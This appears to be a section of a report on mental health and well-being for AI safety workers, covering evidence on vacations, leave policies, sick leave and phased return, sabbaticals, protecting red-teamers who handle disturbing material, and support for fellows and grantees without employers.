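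*I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) pooled 32 studies and found that holidays had a large positive effect on well-being. According to *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* (Reynolds, 2025), people still felt better 21 days after returning than before they left, and the researchers estimate that the gain could last up to 43 days. Older reviews found smaller gains that faded sooner. *Do we recover from vacation?* found a gain of *d* = 0.43 that soon faded. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023), which covered 13 studies and 1,428 people, found a gain of 0.25 that was no longer significant after the first week back.

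The 2025 estimate may be too high. Research on time off has often lacked a comparison group, and *Sabbatical Leave* (Davidson, Eden and colleagues, 2010) cited only two earlier studies that had one. People also tend to rush to finish their work before a holiday, so using a questionnaire from that week as the baseline can exaggerate the benefit.

Both recent reviews give some support to spreading leave over the year. Suppose that someone has 25 days. They could take five separate weeks, or one break of three weeks and two of one week:

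| If the gain lasts | Five breaks | Three breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 of 47 working weeks | 3 of 47 |
| Six weeks | 30 of 47 | 18 of 47 |

This assumes that the benefits of every break last equally long. Reynolds reports that longer holidays had a larger benefit while they lasted, but that the benefit faded faster afterwards, while the 2023 review found that length made no difference. A researcher whose family lives on another continent may still need three weeks in a row, so employers should allow both long and short breaks.

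People who stopped thinking about work gained the most from their holidays. Exercise also helped, more than seeing friends or family did, but rest alone had no significant effect. For someone in AI safety, not thinking about work probably means avoiding AI news as well as work messages.

Taking leave is easier if a named colleague can make decisions in the employee's absence. Before leaving, the employee should write down what is due, what can wait and who decides. The employer also has to allow for leave when planning work. Eight testers who each take five weeks off do the work of 7.2 testers over the year (8 × 47 ÷ 52). A director who plans for eight will end up asking people to cancel holidays or make up the hours when they return. Keeping the first day back free of meetings also helps. The University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting*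 suggests taking a day or two off at home before going back to work.

The legal minimum varies widely between the places where the field works:

| Place | Paid holiday required by law, as of 2022 |
|---|---|
| European Union | At least four weeks |
| UK, where AISI is based | 28 days for virtually all workers |
| US | No national minimum |

An employer can offer more than this. Job applicants should ask for the current handbook and check its date, because benefits change. They should also ask how many days off people on the team took last year, how many weeks of sick leave are on full pay, and how long someone must work there before taking a sabbatical.

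### Unlimited leave and required minimums

Some employers let staff take as much holiday as they like, subject to their manager's approval and the workload. This can leave people unsure how much is acceptable. *Unlimited Paid Time Off Policies* (de Bloom, Syrek and colleagues, 2022) argues that staff then copy their colleagues. If nobody on the team takes more than two weeks, a third week looks like a lack of commitment. Someone who needs extra time may have to explain private problems to get it, and may feel guilty about the work that falls on others.

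People under heavy stress also tend to be bad at noticing that they need a break. A fixed allowance reminds them through unused days, which they can often carry over or exchange for money. Unlimited leave usually removes that reminder. These arguments are plausible, but de Bloom and colleagues had little direct evidence to test them with.

Evidence on whether staff take more time off under unlimited leave is mixed. More than two-thirds of companies that introduced it told the consultancy Mercer that staff took about as much time off as before, and most of the rest said staff took less (Fortune, 2023). Unknown, a British recruitment firm, replaced unlimited leave with a fixed 32 days because nobody had taken more than 21 (Fortune, 2022). But payroll data from Deel show that European workers with unlimited leave took 27 days, compared with 23 for those with a fixed allowance, while both groups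 in North America took about 17 (Fortune, 2025). Companies that offer unlimited leave may differ from others in many ways, so Deel's comparison doesn't show what effect the policy had.

The best evidence for unlimited leave comes from a randomized trial and a field study by Jiayi Bao of the University of North Carolina. In both, the policy increased vacation use and productivity. Part of the improvement in the trial came from attracting stronger workers, which wouldn't help people already on the team.

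A required minimum of leave changes what counts as normal, so employees don't have to justify taking it. *A startup mandated that workers take off at least 20 days* (Burton and Confino, 2023) describes a company where satisfaction rose sharply after it introduced such a rule, though the evidence comes from one company with no comparison group.

A minimum leave requirement only works if someone tracks how much leave people take. EU employers must already keep records to show that staff get their four weeks. A small nonprofit could offer 28 days, require staff to take at least 20, and have managers check each person's total in June and September. Anyone who has taken fewer than 12 days by September would agree dates for more leave with their manager that week. Directors have to follow the same rule, since staff will notice if they don't. The policy fails if people work on days they log as leave,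 so managers should give those days back and find out why the work couldn't wait.

### Company-wide shutdown weeks

When the whole organization shuts down at the same time, nobody sends messages, so there is less to catch up on afterwards. A shutdown also removes the guilt of leaving colleagues to cope. The online counseling startup Spill asked all its employees to take two weeks off at Christmas, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Hyperflexibility Can Benefit — or Burn Out — Your Team*.

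OpenAI closed for a week in the summer of 2025. Gizmodo reported during the closure that the entire staff had the week off to "recharge", but TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* reported that most operations paused while leaders stayed on call. So probably not everyone got a complete break.

OpenAI's motives for the closure are less clear. Meta was trying to hire its researchers at the time, and an internal memo warned that Meta might use the quiet week to press them for an answer. Gizmodo concluded that the closure was meant to counter Meta's recruiting and was not a wellness initiative. It could have been both, since tired staff are easier to recruit. Neither OpenAI nor Meta responded to WIRED's requests for comment, according to TechRepublic. Gizmodo's and TechRepublic's accounts both appeared before the week was over, so they can't show whether people came back rested.

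A nonprofit with nine staff could copy the idea fairly easily. One person would check an emergency phone twice a day, using a short written list of what counts as an emergency, and would get that time back within a month. The director would tell funders the dates in advance and move any deadline that falls in the week after.

If deadlines don't move to allow for a week-long shutdown, people will work longer the week before and after, or quietly work through it. A shutdown can also use up holiday that someone needed for a wedding or a religious festival, so the employer should add the week to the normal allowance. If an organization tests AI models before release, a developer may release one during the shutdown. The organization could instead give half the team one week off and the other half the next. Staff would be interrupted more than in a full shutdown, but someone would be there to run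 the most important tests.

### Sick leave for mental health

Someone too ill to work needs sick leave, and shouldn't have to use their holiday or wait for a shutdown. They should be able to report sick to someone other than their manager, send any doctor's note to an outside bookkeeper and find the sick pay rules without asking anyone. The manager can agree with them on how often to be in touch. A short message every two weeks that doesn't mention work is enough for many people, while others will want more contact or none.

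People on sick leave, such as the AISI staff who are off with stress, may also need treatment and changes to their work. Cochrane's *What are the best ways to help people with depression go back* reviewed 45 trials with 12,109 people, published up to April 2020. These were the main results within the first year:

| Help | Effect on sick leave | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical care plus changes at work | About 25 fewer days per person | Moderate |
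| Psychological therapy alone | About 15 fewer days | Low |
| Changes at work alone | Possibly more days | Low |

The figure of 25 days is less certain than it looks. The trials measured sick leave in different ways, so Cochrane pooled their results as an effect size of 0.25 and then converted that into days. Getting 25 days from that effect size implies a standard deviation of about 100 days a year. Cochrane also converted the same effect into half a day less sick leave every two weeks, or only 13 days a year. An employer can reasonably expect a reduction somewhere between the two.

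The combined approach also didn't increase the number of people at work after a year or more. It seems to bring people back sooner, without helping those who would otherwise have stayed off for good. The finding that changes at work may increase sick leave rests on two studies with 130 participants, so it is a reason to make sure that people given shorter hours also get treatment, rather than to refuse them the shorter hours.

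Later reviews mostly support this. *Effective interventions to reduce sick leave in workers with mental illnesses* (Shiri, Varje and Toppinen-Tanner, 2025) covered 75 trials, only ten of which had no serious risk of bias, and concluded that therapy combined with adjustments at work is more effective than either alone. *Effects of work-directed interventions on return-to-work in people on sick-leave* (Brämberg, Åhsberg and colleagues, 2024) found low-certainty evidence that work-focused CBT sped up people's return. In one Danish trial, this CBT consisted of six one-hour sessions with a psychologist over 16 weeks and an optional workplace intervention. A Swedish trial tested structured conversations in which the employee and their immediate supervisor worked out what would make a return possible. All eight trials in this review came from Scandinavia or the Netherlands, where public services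 provide much of the support that a small American nonprofit would have to arrange itself.

Covering for someone is easier if they have already shared their plans and files. OpenAI had to cover for two senior executives who went on leave for health reasons in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). One of them, Fidji Simo, later gave up the company's number two job for health reasons but stayed as an adviser, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. OpenAI said Simo had worked on the handover with Greg Brockman, another of its leaders. A smaller role, such as adviser, could also suit a researcher who can't yet return to their old one, though junior staff may not feel able to ask for it.

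### Hanna's first six weeks back

Suppose Hanna, the researcher who tests whether models help with cyberattacks, didn't improve after her manager moved her deadlines. Her doctor diagnosed depression and signed her off work for six weeks. She is now in therapy, and she and her doctor think she can return to work part-time.

Cochrane counts a gradual return among the possible changes at work but sets no timetable. The plan below is an illustration, which Hanna, her doctor and her manager would adjust before she starts:

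| Week | Hours | Duties | Check-ins with her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (three mornings) | Reads a one-page summary of what has changed; ignores old email | First and last day |
| 2 | 16 (four mornings) | Reviews a colleague's completed tests | Twice |
| 3 | 20 (five mornings) | Runs one test with no deadline | Once, to decide whether the pace is right |
| 4 | 24 (four short days) | Runs more tests and rejoins the Monday meeting | Once |
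| 5 | 32 (four full days) | Takes back her own tests, with one deadline | Once |
| 6 | 40 | Normal work, but no on-call duty or second project | Once, then every two weeks for three months |

Therapy appointments count as working time. If a week goes badly, Hanna repeats it before adding hours. If she has to repeat it twice, she sees her doctor again. She can also speed up. IOSH's *Return to work after common mental disorders* reports that researchers at Tilburg University found some people return much faster than others, so the manager shouldn't hold her to week 3 only because the table schedules it.

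The manager and Hanna also agree who will know what:

| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| Her doctor and therapist | Her diagnosis and treatment |
| Her manager | Her hours, her duties and any warning signs she wants the manager to watch for |
| The bookkeeper | Her dates and pay |
| The two senior researchers | Her current tasks, and that new requests go through the manager |
| Everyone else on the team | That she is working part-time until a certain date |
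| The funder | The new delivery date |

Hanna may tell people more, but nobody should do it for her.

The nonprofit has to plan for the lost time. Hanna works 144 hours instead of 240 during the six weeks of her phased return, so the nonprofit loses 96 hours in addition to the 240 lost to her sick leave. If her seven colleagues other than the manager made up all 336 hours, each would work four extra hours a week for 12 weeks, and the extra work might make one of them ill too. The manager should therefore keep the second project on hold and either hire a contractor for the urgent tests or ask the funder for more time. Cutting Hanna's pay during the phased return would push her to come back too fast, so the employer should pay her full salary if it can.

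A plan like this can fail without anyone noticing. Hanna may feel guilty and work full days at home while recording 12 hours a week, so her manager should ask about that directly. The senior researchers may start giving her conflicting instructions again, or her manager may stop checking in once she is back to 40 hours. *The Role of Healthcare Providers in Sustainable Return-to-Work* (2025) reports that many people still have difficulties after they return, so Hanna's check-ins continue for three more months.

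### Sabbaticals

A sabbatical is a long break, often paid, that staff earn after several years. Davidson and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether it relieves burnout. They followed 129 academics in Israel, New Zealand and the US who went on sabbatical and matched each with a colleague of the same sex, rank, seniority and department who stayed at work. Everyone filled in questionnaires before, during and after the sabbatical:

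| Average score | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout, on sabbatical | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Burnout, colleagues at work | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Stress, on sabbatical | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Stress, colleagues at work | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |

The effect on burnout is the change among those on sabbatical minus the change among their colleagues, divided by the initial standard deviation of 1.33:

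- During: (1.08 − 0.03) ÷ 1.33 ≈ 0.79
- After: (0.19 − 0.07) ÷ 1.33 ≈ 0.09

The sabbatical had a large effect while it lasted, but almost none of it remained by the middle of the next semester, though stress was still about 0.4 standard deviations lower by the same calculation.

Davidson and colleagues put most weight on detachment and advise employers to leave people alone while they are away. Academics who detached from their usual work had less burnout during the sabbatical than those who didn't (1.22 against 1.47), and only the detached group was still significantly less burned out afterwards than before. But both groups ended at about the same level (2.14 for the detached group and 2.13 for the others). The detached group improved more because it started higher, at 2.60 against 2.34, and regression to the mean could explain some of the extra improvement. Detachment probably makes the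 time off better, but this study is weak evidence that it makes the benefit last.

The academics had an average age of 56, and nearly all had permanent posts. They kept doing some research while away. Only 129 of the 819 people invited while on sabbatical were included in the analysis, and those who had a bad time may have been less likely to finish the study. A 28-year-old on a one-year contract may find a long break much less restful.

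For a nonprofit with nine staff, 12 weeks off after every five years would mean about 1.8 sabbaticals a year. At a salary of $100,000, each costs about $23,000 in pay, so the nonprofit would spend roughly $42,000 a year before paying anyone to cover. That is nearly six times the $7,200 for three people's therapy in the earlier example. The lasting effect on burnout is too small to justify this cost, so the main reason to offer sabbaticals would have to be keeping experienced people. HRD's *Give your employees a sabbatical. The ROI will surprise you* reports lower turnover at companies that offer them. But the expert it interviews founded The Sabbatical Project, and companies that can afford sabbaticals may have lower turnover because they are better places to work in other ways.

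Some employers temporarily promote a junior colleague to cover for someone on leave, which Eddy, an HR software company, recommends as a way to try someone out in the role. That works only if someone else takes over the junior colleague's old tasks. The organization should agree on the dates at least six months ahead and decide which projects will stop. A sabbatical that staff can't take until their fifth year is a poor treatment for burnout, because they may be exhausted by their second.

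### Resigning in order to recover

Hieu Pham would probably not have qualified for such leave, because he had been at OpenAI for just over seven months when he announced in February 2026 that he was leaving with burnout. He was a member of technical staff who had earlier worked on Grok-3 at xAI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout*. Hindustan Times reported that he planned to take a break from the leading AI companies, move to Vietnam with his family, try something new and look for a cure.

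Pham doesn't mention sick leave in his post. He may have been offered it, taken some already or never wanted it, so his departure is no evidence that OpenAI refused him leave. He also may not have wanted to go back to the same work, in which case leave would only have delayed the decision.

Resigning to rest ends a person's salary and, in the US, often their health insurance, when they may need treatment. Someone on a work visa may also have to leave the country. Grantees without paid leave also lose income whenever they stop working.

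When an exhausted employee resigns, the manager should ask whether they want to leave the job or need to stop working for a while. If the employee isn't sure, the manager can offer paid sick leave and agree to put the resignation on hold until a set date. If the employee is sure about leaving, the manager should accept the resignation, help them find out how long their insurance lasts, and tell them whether they could apply to come back.

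## Protecting staff who test AI with disturbing material

Some AI safety staff have to read, watch or write things that most people would avoid. To find out whether a model will help a stalker or encourage a teenager to self-harm, someone has to ask it to, usually many times and in different ways. Such attempts to make a model misbehave are part of red-teaming. Not all red-teaming is disturbing. Hanna's cyberattack tests may be stressful because of deadlines, but she mostly reads code. An employer should first work out which tests expose staff to disturbing material.

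### What the work does to people

A red-teamer may pose as a harasser or terrorist, invent a plan that person might use, and judge how harmful the model's answer is, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). Content moderators mainly judge what other people post. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one red-teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. This is a form of moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values.

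Knowing that nobody real gets hurt doesn't remove the stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even when she communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

The most direct measurement of how red-teaming affects testers comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Twenty students and graduates of regional South Korean universities spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots disparage people like them. Their distress rose sharply (*d* = 1.08), and five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. This before-and-after comparison had no follow-up, so it shows an immediate reaction but not whether the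 distress lasted. People testing for insults to other groups may react less strongly.

The best evidence on longer-term effects is about content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 of them, mostly in lower-wage countries. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48% scored above the cutoff for depression. Questionnaires can overstate the problem. Among 19 American moderators, five scored above the PTSD cutoff, but only one met the criteria in a clinical interview. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 data labelers and technical support workers. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so we can't tell how much of this the work caused.

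### Methods from four other professions

Pendse and colleagues compare each part of red-teaming with a profession that has faced something similar:

| Part of the work | Profession | What red teams could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Playing an abuser | Actors | A routine for leaving the role; talking with other red-teamers about how it felt |
| Imagining one harm after another | Mental health professionals | Varied assignments; seeing the work as part of a shared effort |
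| Recording what the model produced | Conflict photographers | Personal exposure limits, a list of warning signs, rituals before and after viewing |
| Doing it all again | Content moderators | Smaller images, no sound, paid peer supporters, confidential help |

Pendse and colleagues tested none of these proposals on red-teamers. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards with their red-teamers, including warnings, a short session, a breathing exercise and a closing conversation. But every participant received all of them, and the last distress questionnaire came before the breathing exercise, so the study can't show whether any of them helped.

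The AURA study asked workers what they needed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed, and interviewed 22. They then discussed their recommendations with 14 people in workshops. The recommendations have four pillars:

- Recruitment: tell applicants what the work may do to them, and keep training them after they start.
- Tooling: let people adjust how they see the material.
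- Adaptive wellness: offer several kinds of support, because people react differently.
- Retention: show people what their work achieved and give them a career path.

Only nine of the 67 survey respondents were red-teamers, and workshop participants may like a recommendation that doesn't help them. Employers therefore have to rely mostly on judgment when choosing safeguards, and can start with cheap ones that are unlikely to do harm.

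### Consent before the first test

Applicants learn very little from a job advertisement that only mentions "adversarial testing". Employers should name the kinds of material, say whether they include images or sound, estimate the weekly hours, and explain whether the tester will have to write as an abuser. One AURA participant called their team's current job description "absurdly vague". Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for many clients, often get little or no warning about graphic material, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

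Kim and colleagues warned people in the recruitment notice, explained the risks again just before the session, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. One person stopped ten minutes early. They also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counseling. Employers shouldn't copy this screening, since many countries restrict what employers can ask job applicants about their health. They can instead let people decline a category of material without giving a reason, and ask again whenever the material changes.

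Consent means little if refusing is risky, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may not be able to turn down a request. A refusal can also shift the work to someone with less power. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One woman described how men uncomfortable with testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers then gave the task to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. A manager who accepts a refusal should therefore check who ends up with the work.

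### Exposure limits, rotation and filters

Nobody knows how many hours of exposure are safe. Red-teamers in the AURA survey typically worked with the material for 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Across all respondents, longer unbroken exposure correlated with worse sleep (0.43), but that doesn't show which caused which. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms. However, most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, probably because employers capped it, so the study could easily have missed the effect of longer days.

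A cap of 90 minutes a day is a reasonable place to start. Suppose that a two-week round of tests includes 120 hours of abusive material:

- Two specialists: 120 ÷ 2 ÷ 10 days = 6 hours a day each
- Eight testers: 120 ÷ 8 ÷ 10 days = 1.5 hours a day each

If two of the eight decline, the other six can do only 90 hours within the cap. The manager has to find more people, get more time or cut 30 hours of testing. Raising the cap would unfairly shift those hours onto the six who agreed to help.

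The calendar or the testing software should end each session, so that the time limit doesn't depend on testers noticing that they have had enough. Someone who has just found a way past a model's safeguards will want to keep going, and 14 of Kim's 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short.

Pendse and colleagues suggest varied assignments because social workers tire more when their cases are all alike. A tester could spend Monday on harassment, Tuesday on fraud and Wednesday writing reports. However, testers new to a topic may miss coded language that a specialist would recognize. Pairing each of them with a specialist for the first few sessions would help, provided the specialist's hours also count toward the cap.

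Filters can make disturbing material easier to work with. AURA respondents rated controls over the speed of video and audio as the most useful tools, at 4.1 out of 5. Kim and colleagues cite research on image moderation which found that showing pictures in grayscale reduced the burden without harming people's judgment, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. But 24 of the 67 AURA respondents could turn video off and never did, so it makes sense to show images small and in grayscale, with sound off, by default, and let testers reveal more when they need it.

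Prepared prompts can help staff who would otherwise have to write abuse themselves, a task that filters don't make easier. One red-teamer found it reassuring to run prompts from a list, knowing that they were someone else's idea.

Automation can take over some of the work, but the remaining staff may then see a larger share of disturbing material. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this in data labeling, where software takes the routine tasks and people get more of the sensitive material. Suppose a tester reads 50 answers in a 90-minute session and ten are disturbing. If software removes the harmless ones, the tester may read 50 disturbing answers in the same time, so the session should be shorter. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that automation can hide the remaining workers and draw money away from their support, so an employer shouldn't cut the counseling budget just because the team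 has shrunk.

### Getting out of the role

A tester who has spent an hour writing as a stalker needs a clear way to leave the role. Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate computer profile and alias for red-teaming, and thinking of the attacker as a different person whom the tester works alongside. At the end of a session, the tester could log out of that profile, write one sentence about what the test might prevent, and go for a walk. Nobody has shown that this routine works for red-teamers, but it takes only a few minutes.

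How a team defines success also affects its testers. One of Kim's participants, a student, tried repeatedly to make a chatbot insult people like him. Every attempt failed, and he felt ashamed of having tried to make it call him inferior. Kim and colleagues recommend counting a model's safe answers as achievements. This is also technically useful, because a developer needs to know which safeguards worked. Managers can later tell testers which problems the developer fixed because of the testing.

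Recovery has to be part of the paid schedule. Many AURA participants felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time or volume, and one said they would be less likely to attend career events that cut into their "production hours". With half an hour of recovery after each 90-minute session, the 120 hours in the example become 160 hours of paid time:

120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 sessions  
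120 + (80 × 0.5) = 160 hours

Testers can also watch for their own warning signs. Conflict journalists use a list called BEEP, for behavior, emotions, existential thinking and physical state. A tester might write down that under strain they drink more, cry easily, doubt that the work matters and feel sick, then check the list every Friday. The list should stay with the tester, because if a manager collects it, it becomes surveillance and people will stop answering honestly.

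### No compulsory debriefing after a shock

WHO advises against psychological debriefing, such as calling staff together the same afternoon to go over something terrible they saw, as a way to prevent later symptoms. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), found no benefit from a single individual session. After 6 to 13 months, people who had been debriefed had slightly worse PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). By three years, the difference was 0.17 and could easily have been due to chance. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

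*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that six of the 11 trials in an earlier version of that review found no effect and two found harm, with harm more likely in the trials that followed people longest. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* says that going over the event again may do harm by interfering with the recovery most people make by themselves.

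*Revisiting the debriefing debate*, which looked only at trauma at work, found four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with significant harm, but no consistent benefit overall. Many of the people in the Cochrane trials had also been through a single event, such as a car crash, which is quite different from months of reading abusive text. Still, none of this evidence justifies making debriefing mandatory. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits from offering more sessions, but the evidence was too weak to recommend such programs for everyone exposed to trauma.

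Actors use "debriefing" to mean talking about how it felt to play a part. Red-teamers can do the same if they want to, without describing the worst material again. If something in the material shocks a tester, the manager should let them stop for the day on full pay, ask whether they want company, and not press for details. The technical report can wait, or a colleague can write it. The manager should check in the next day and again after a few weeks. If the tester still has nightmares, intrusive images or trouble working, a clinician should assess them.

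### When counseling goes unused

All 67 AURA respondents said they had access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Some probably didn't need it, like the red-teamer who said the work hadn't affected them enough. But another content worker found the sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems from outside work. Moderators in other studies worried that the counselor would report to their employer, or that what they described would traumatize the counselor.

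An employee assistance program has the same weaknesses. Gillespie and colleagues add that job insecurity, relentless performance targets and nondisclosure agreements also keep people away. At one public red-teaming event, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event was safe. It could equally mean that people didn't want to be seen asking for help.

The evidence on support programs for content moderators is thin. In a study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues or had mental health services available were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. People tend to seek counseling when they feel worst, so this doesn't show that counseling fails. The findings do suggest that employers should also pay for time with peers. Pendse and colleagues propose paying current and former content moderators to act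 as peer supporters. Talking to peers can also spare workers' families from hearing about the material, which one worker compared to secondhand smoke.

The counselor should know what red-teaming involves, work for an outside organization, and tell testers exactly what the employer will learn. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a sensible choice because it works on negative thoughts and avoidance, which Gauthier and colleagues found predicted worse symptoms three months later. But negative thoughts are also part of depression, so this finding doesn't show that changing them would prevent it. The nondisclosure agreement should explicitly allow testers to tell a clinician what they saw and to tell peers how they feel.

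### Contractors and care after the contract

Many red-teamers work on short contracts, without health insurance from the company whose model they test. One AURA participant said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", meaning staff from outside firms. A contractor may see the same material as an employee and have nobody to call about it. Contracts should give contractors the same exposure limits, paid recovery time and access to a counselor as employees, along with pay for any session they have to stop early.

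Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which provides health insurance to members who earn or work enough in a year, even if they work for several employers. Red-teamers have no such body yet, so whoever commissions the tests has to pay for their care.

Support should continue after the work ends, because reactions can come late. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for a week of free counseling, and nobody reported lasting distress, but a week is too short to rule it out. A client could instead let contractors claim up to six counseling sessions over the following year, through an outside bookkeeper. At $200 a session, six sessions cost $1,200 per person, so the client would pay $3,600 if three of ten contractors used them all. The client should budget for this before testing starts, because a contractor who falls ill six months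 later will have little power to ask for the money.

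## Supporting people who have no employer

Contractors who test AI models at least have a client who can pay for their counseling, but fellows, grantees, volunteers and job-seekers often have nobody to do so. Sick pay, a phased return, an employee assistance program and the legal right to adjustments usually depend on having an employer. Employees may also have a manager like Hanna's, who notices two late drafts and asks what is wrong. When an independent researcher falls behind, nobody may ask until a funder wants the final report months later.

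### How many people work this way

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz and colleagues, 2026), a post announcing the Generator Residency, is the source of the usual figure of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. The figure is a projection for 20 programs, based on public and private information and extrapolated from actual numbers through late 2024. Topaz and colleagues expected about 300 more places in seven programs for other roles, such as journalism and founding organizations.

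These are places over a whole year, so they can't be compared directly with the field's roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents. If the average place lasts 12 weeks (an assumption), the number of research fellows at any one time is

2,000 to 2,500 × 12 ÷ 52 ≈ 460 to 580

Some of these places are part-time, and some people take several. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another one.

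Grantees and job-seekers are harder to count. Bene looked for figures during the August 2026 forum discussion and found no census that separates stable jobs from fellowships, grants and unemployment. MATS, a fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, tracked 18 people who had finished its extension program. Five months later, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed, so half had no employer. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but even graduates of a prestigious program can spend months without a job.

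Many more people never get a place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Rejection is weaker evidence of low ability than it seems, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Programs could explain this in the rejection email, list similar programs that are still open, and tell people who narrowly missed out that they met the standard. This takes almost no effort, and it may stop someone from concluding that they aren't good enough for the field.

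### Help inside a fellowship

No single measure replaces an employer, but several cover part of what one provides:

| Substitute | Who can use it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager or wellbeing staff | Current fellows | Usually with the program |
| Shared office | Members, and fellows of programs based there | With the membership or program |
| Therapy and time off in a grant | Grantees whose funder agrees to pay | With the grant |
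| Bridging grant | People between posts whom a funder selects | After a fixed number of months |
| Community health contact | Usually anyone in the community | No fixed date |

A research manager helps fellows plan their projects and deal with obstacles, while a mentor advises on the science. Someone who meets a fellow every week is in a good position to notice that the fellow isn't sleeping or is trying to do three projects at once. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says research managers are particularly hard to find, and the Pivotal fellowship was advertising for them while it recruited fellows. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so programs can widen their search.

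Wellbeing staff should have no role in the research, so that fellows can talk to them without worrying that it will affect their projects. Programs with few staff may not be able to employ anyone for this. Kairos, which runs the large SPAR research program, had only three staff in January 2026 and aimed to keep the cost of each extra participant low. Several such programs could share an outside counselor who knows the field.

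Mental health care would cost little compared with what a well-funded fellowship already spends. In its autumn 2026 round, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. Weekly therapy at $200 a session would take about 17% of a fellow's stipend. If the program paid for six sessions each for a third of its fellows, the cost would average $400 across all fellows, compared with about $18,000 per fellow for computing over the ten-week program.

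Programs mostly publish results about careers. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organizations in the field. These figures don't show how alumni coped, and Bene suspects that many who stayed in the field were moving between temporary posts. A program could ask in its final survey whether participants needed help with their mental health and whether they got it.

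### Offices and someone to contact

Shared offices give independent researchers colleagues to eat lunch with and a workplace they can leave at the end of the day. Some offices are open to individuals, while others mainly serve programs. Generator residents, for example, worked at Constellation and received a stipend and housing.

The need for company is clearest outside the hubs. In a survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked on AI safety or hoped to, 26 of the 36 who answered had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. Most of the sample were not yet working in the field. The organizer who ran the survey began exploring shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, partly because so many of the interviews had been sad. Shared offices could plausibly help, but a survey of loneliness isn't evidence that they do. Before signing a lease, an organizer could book a room one day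 a week for three months and see who keeps coming.

An office also needs enough people nearby. Someone who had spent about three years in places with little or no local EA community found online contact much worse than meeting in person, but far better than nothing. A monthly video call with the same few people helped most, and a remote grantee can start one right away.

Community health contacts are people appointed by a program, event or movement to hear concerns about conflict, harassment or someone's safety. They can help a fellow who is having trouble with a mentor, or a volunteer who has no manager. They don't replace a therapist or a crisis line. Before sharing anything sensitive, people should ask what the contact writes down, who can read it, and whether the contact ever advises funders or programs about applicants.

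Volunteers also need permission to stop. Whoever recruits them should agree with them at the start on an end date and a deputy, so that a student who runs a university group can take a month off without the group closing.

### Budgeting for rest and therapy

Grantees often budget only for the time they expect to work. Suppose that a project needs 45 weeks of work and the researcher lives on $60,000 a year, or about $1,154 a week. A budget that allows for ordinary absence looks like this:

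- 45 weeks of work: $51,900
- Five weeks of holiday and two of sick leave: $8,100
- Twelve therapy sessions at $200: $2,400
- Total: $62,400

Including time off makes the funding request 20% larger than one for working time alone. Applicants who leave it out may look cheaper, but they will also get ill, and will then either work while ill or deliver late. In the US, the budget should also include health insurance.

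The terms of a grant matter as much as the amount. The agreement should let grantees take sick leave without asking permission and postpone the final report by as many weeks as they were ill. Grantees need to tell the funder the new date, but they don't need to share a diagnosis. They can return any therapy money they don't use.

### The months between posts

When a fellowship ends, income, housing and daily company can all stop in the same week. The autumn MATS round ended on December 4, 2026. A fellow on its field-building track who applied for a grant on the first day, September 28, could still have been waiting for an answer after the round ended. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving promises most decisions within three months, which for this fellow means by December 28. Applicants can request a faster answer but may not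 get one.

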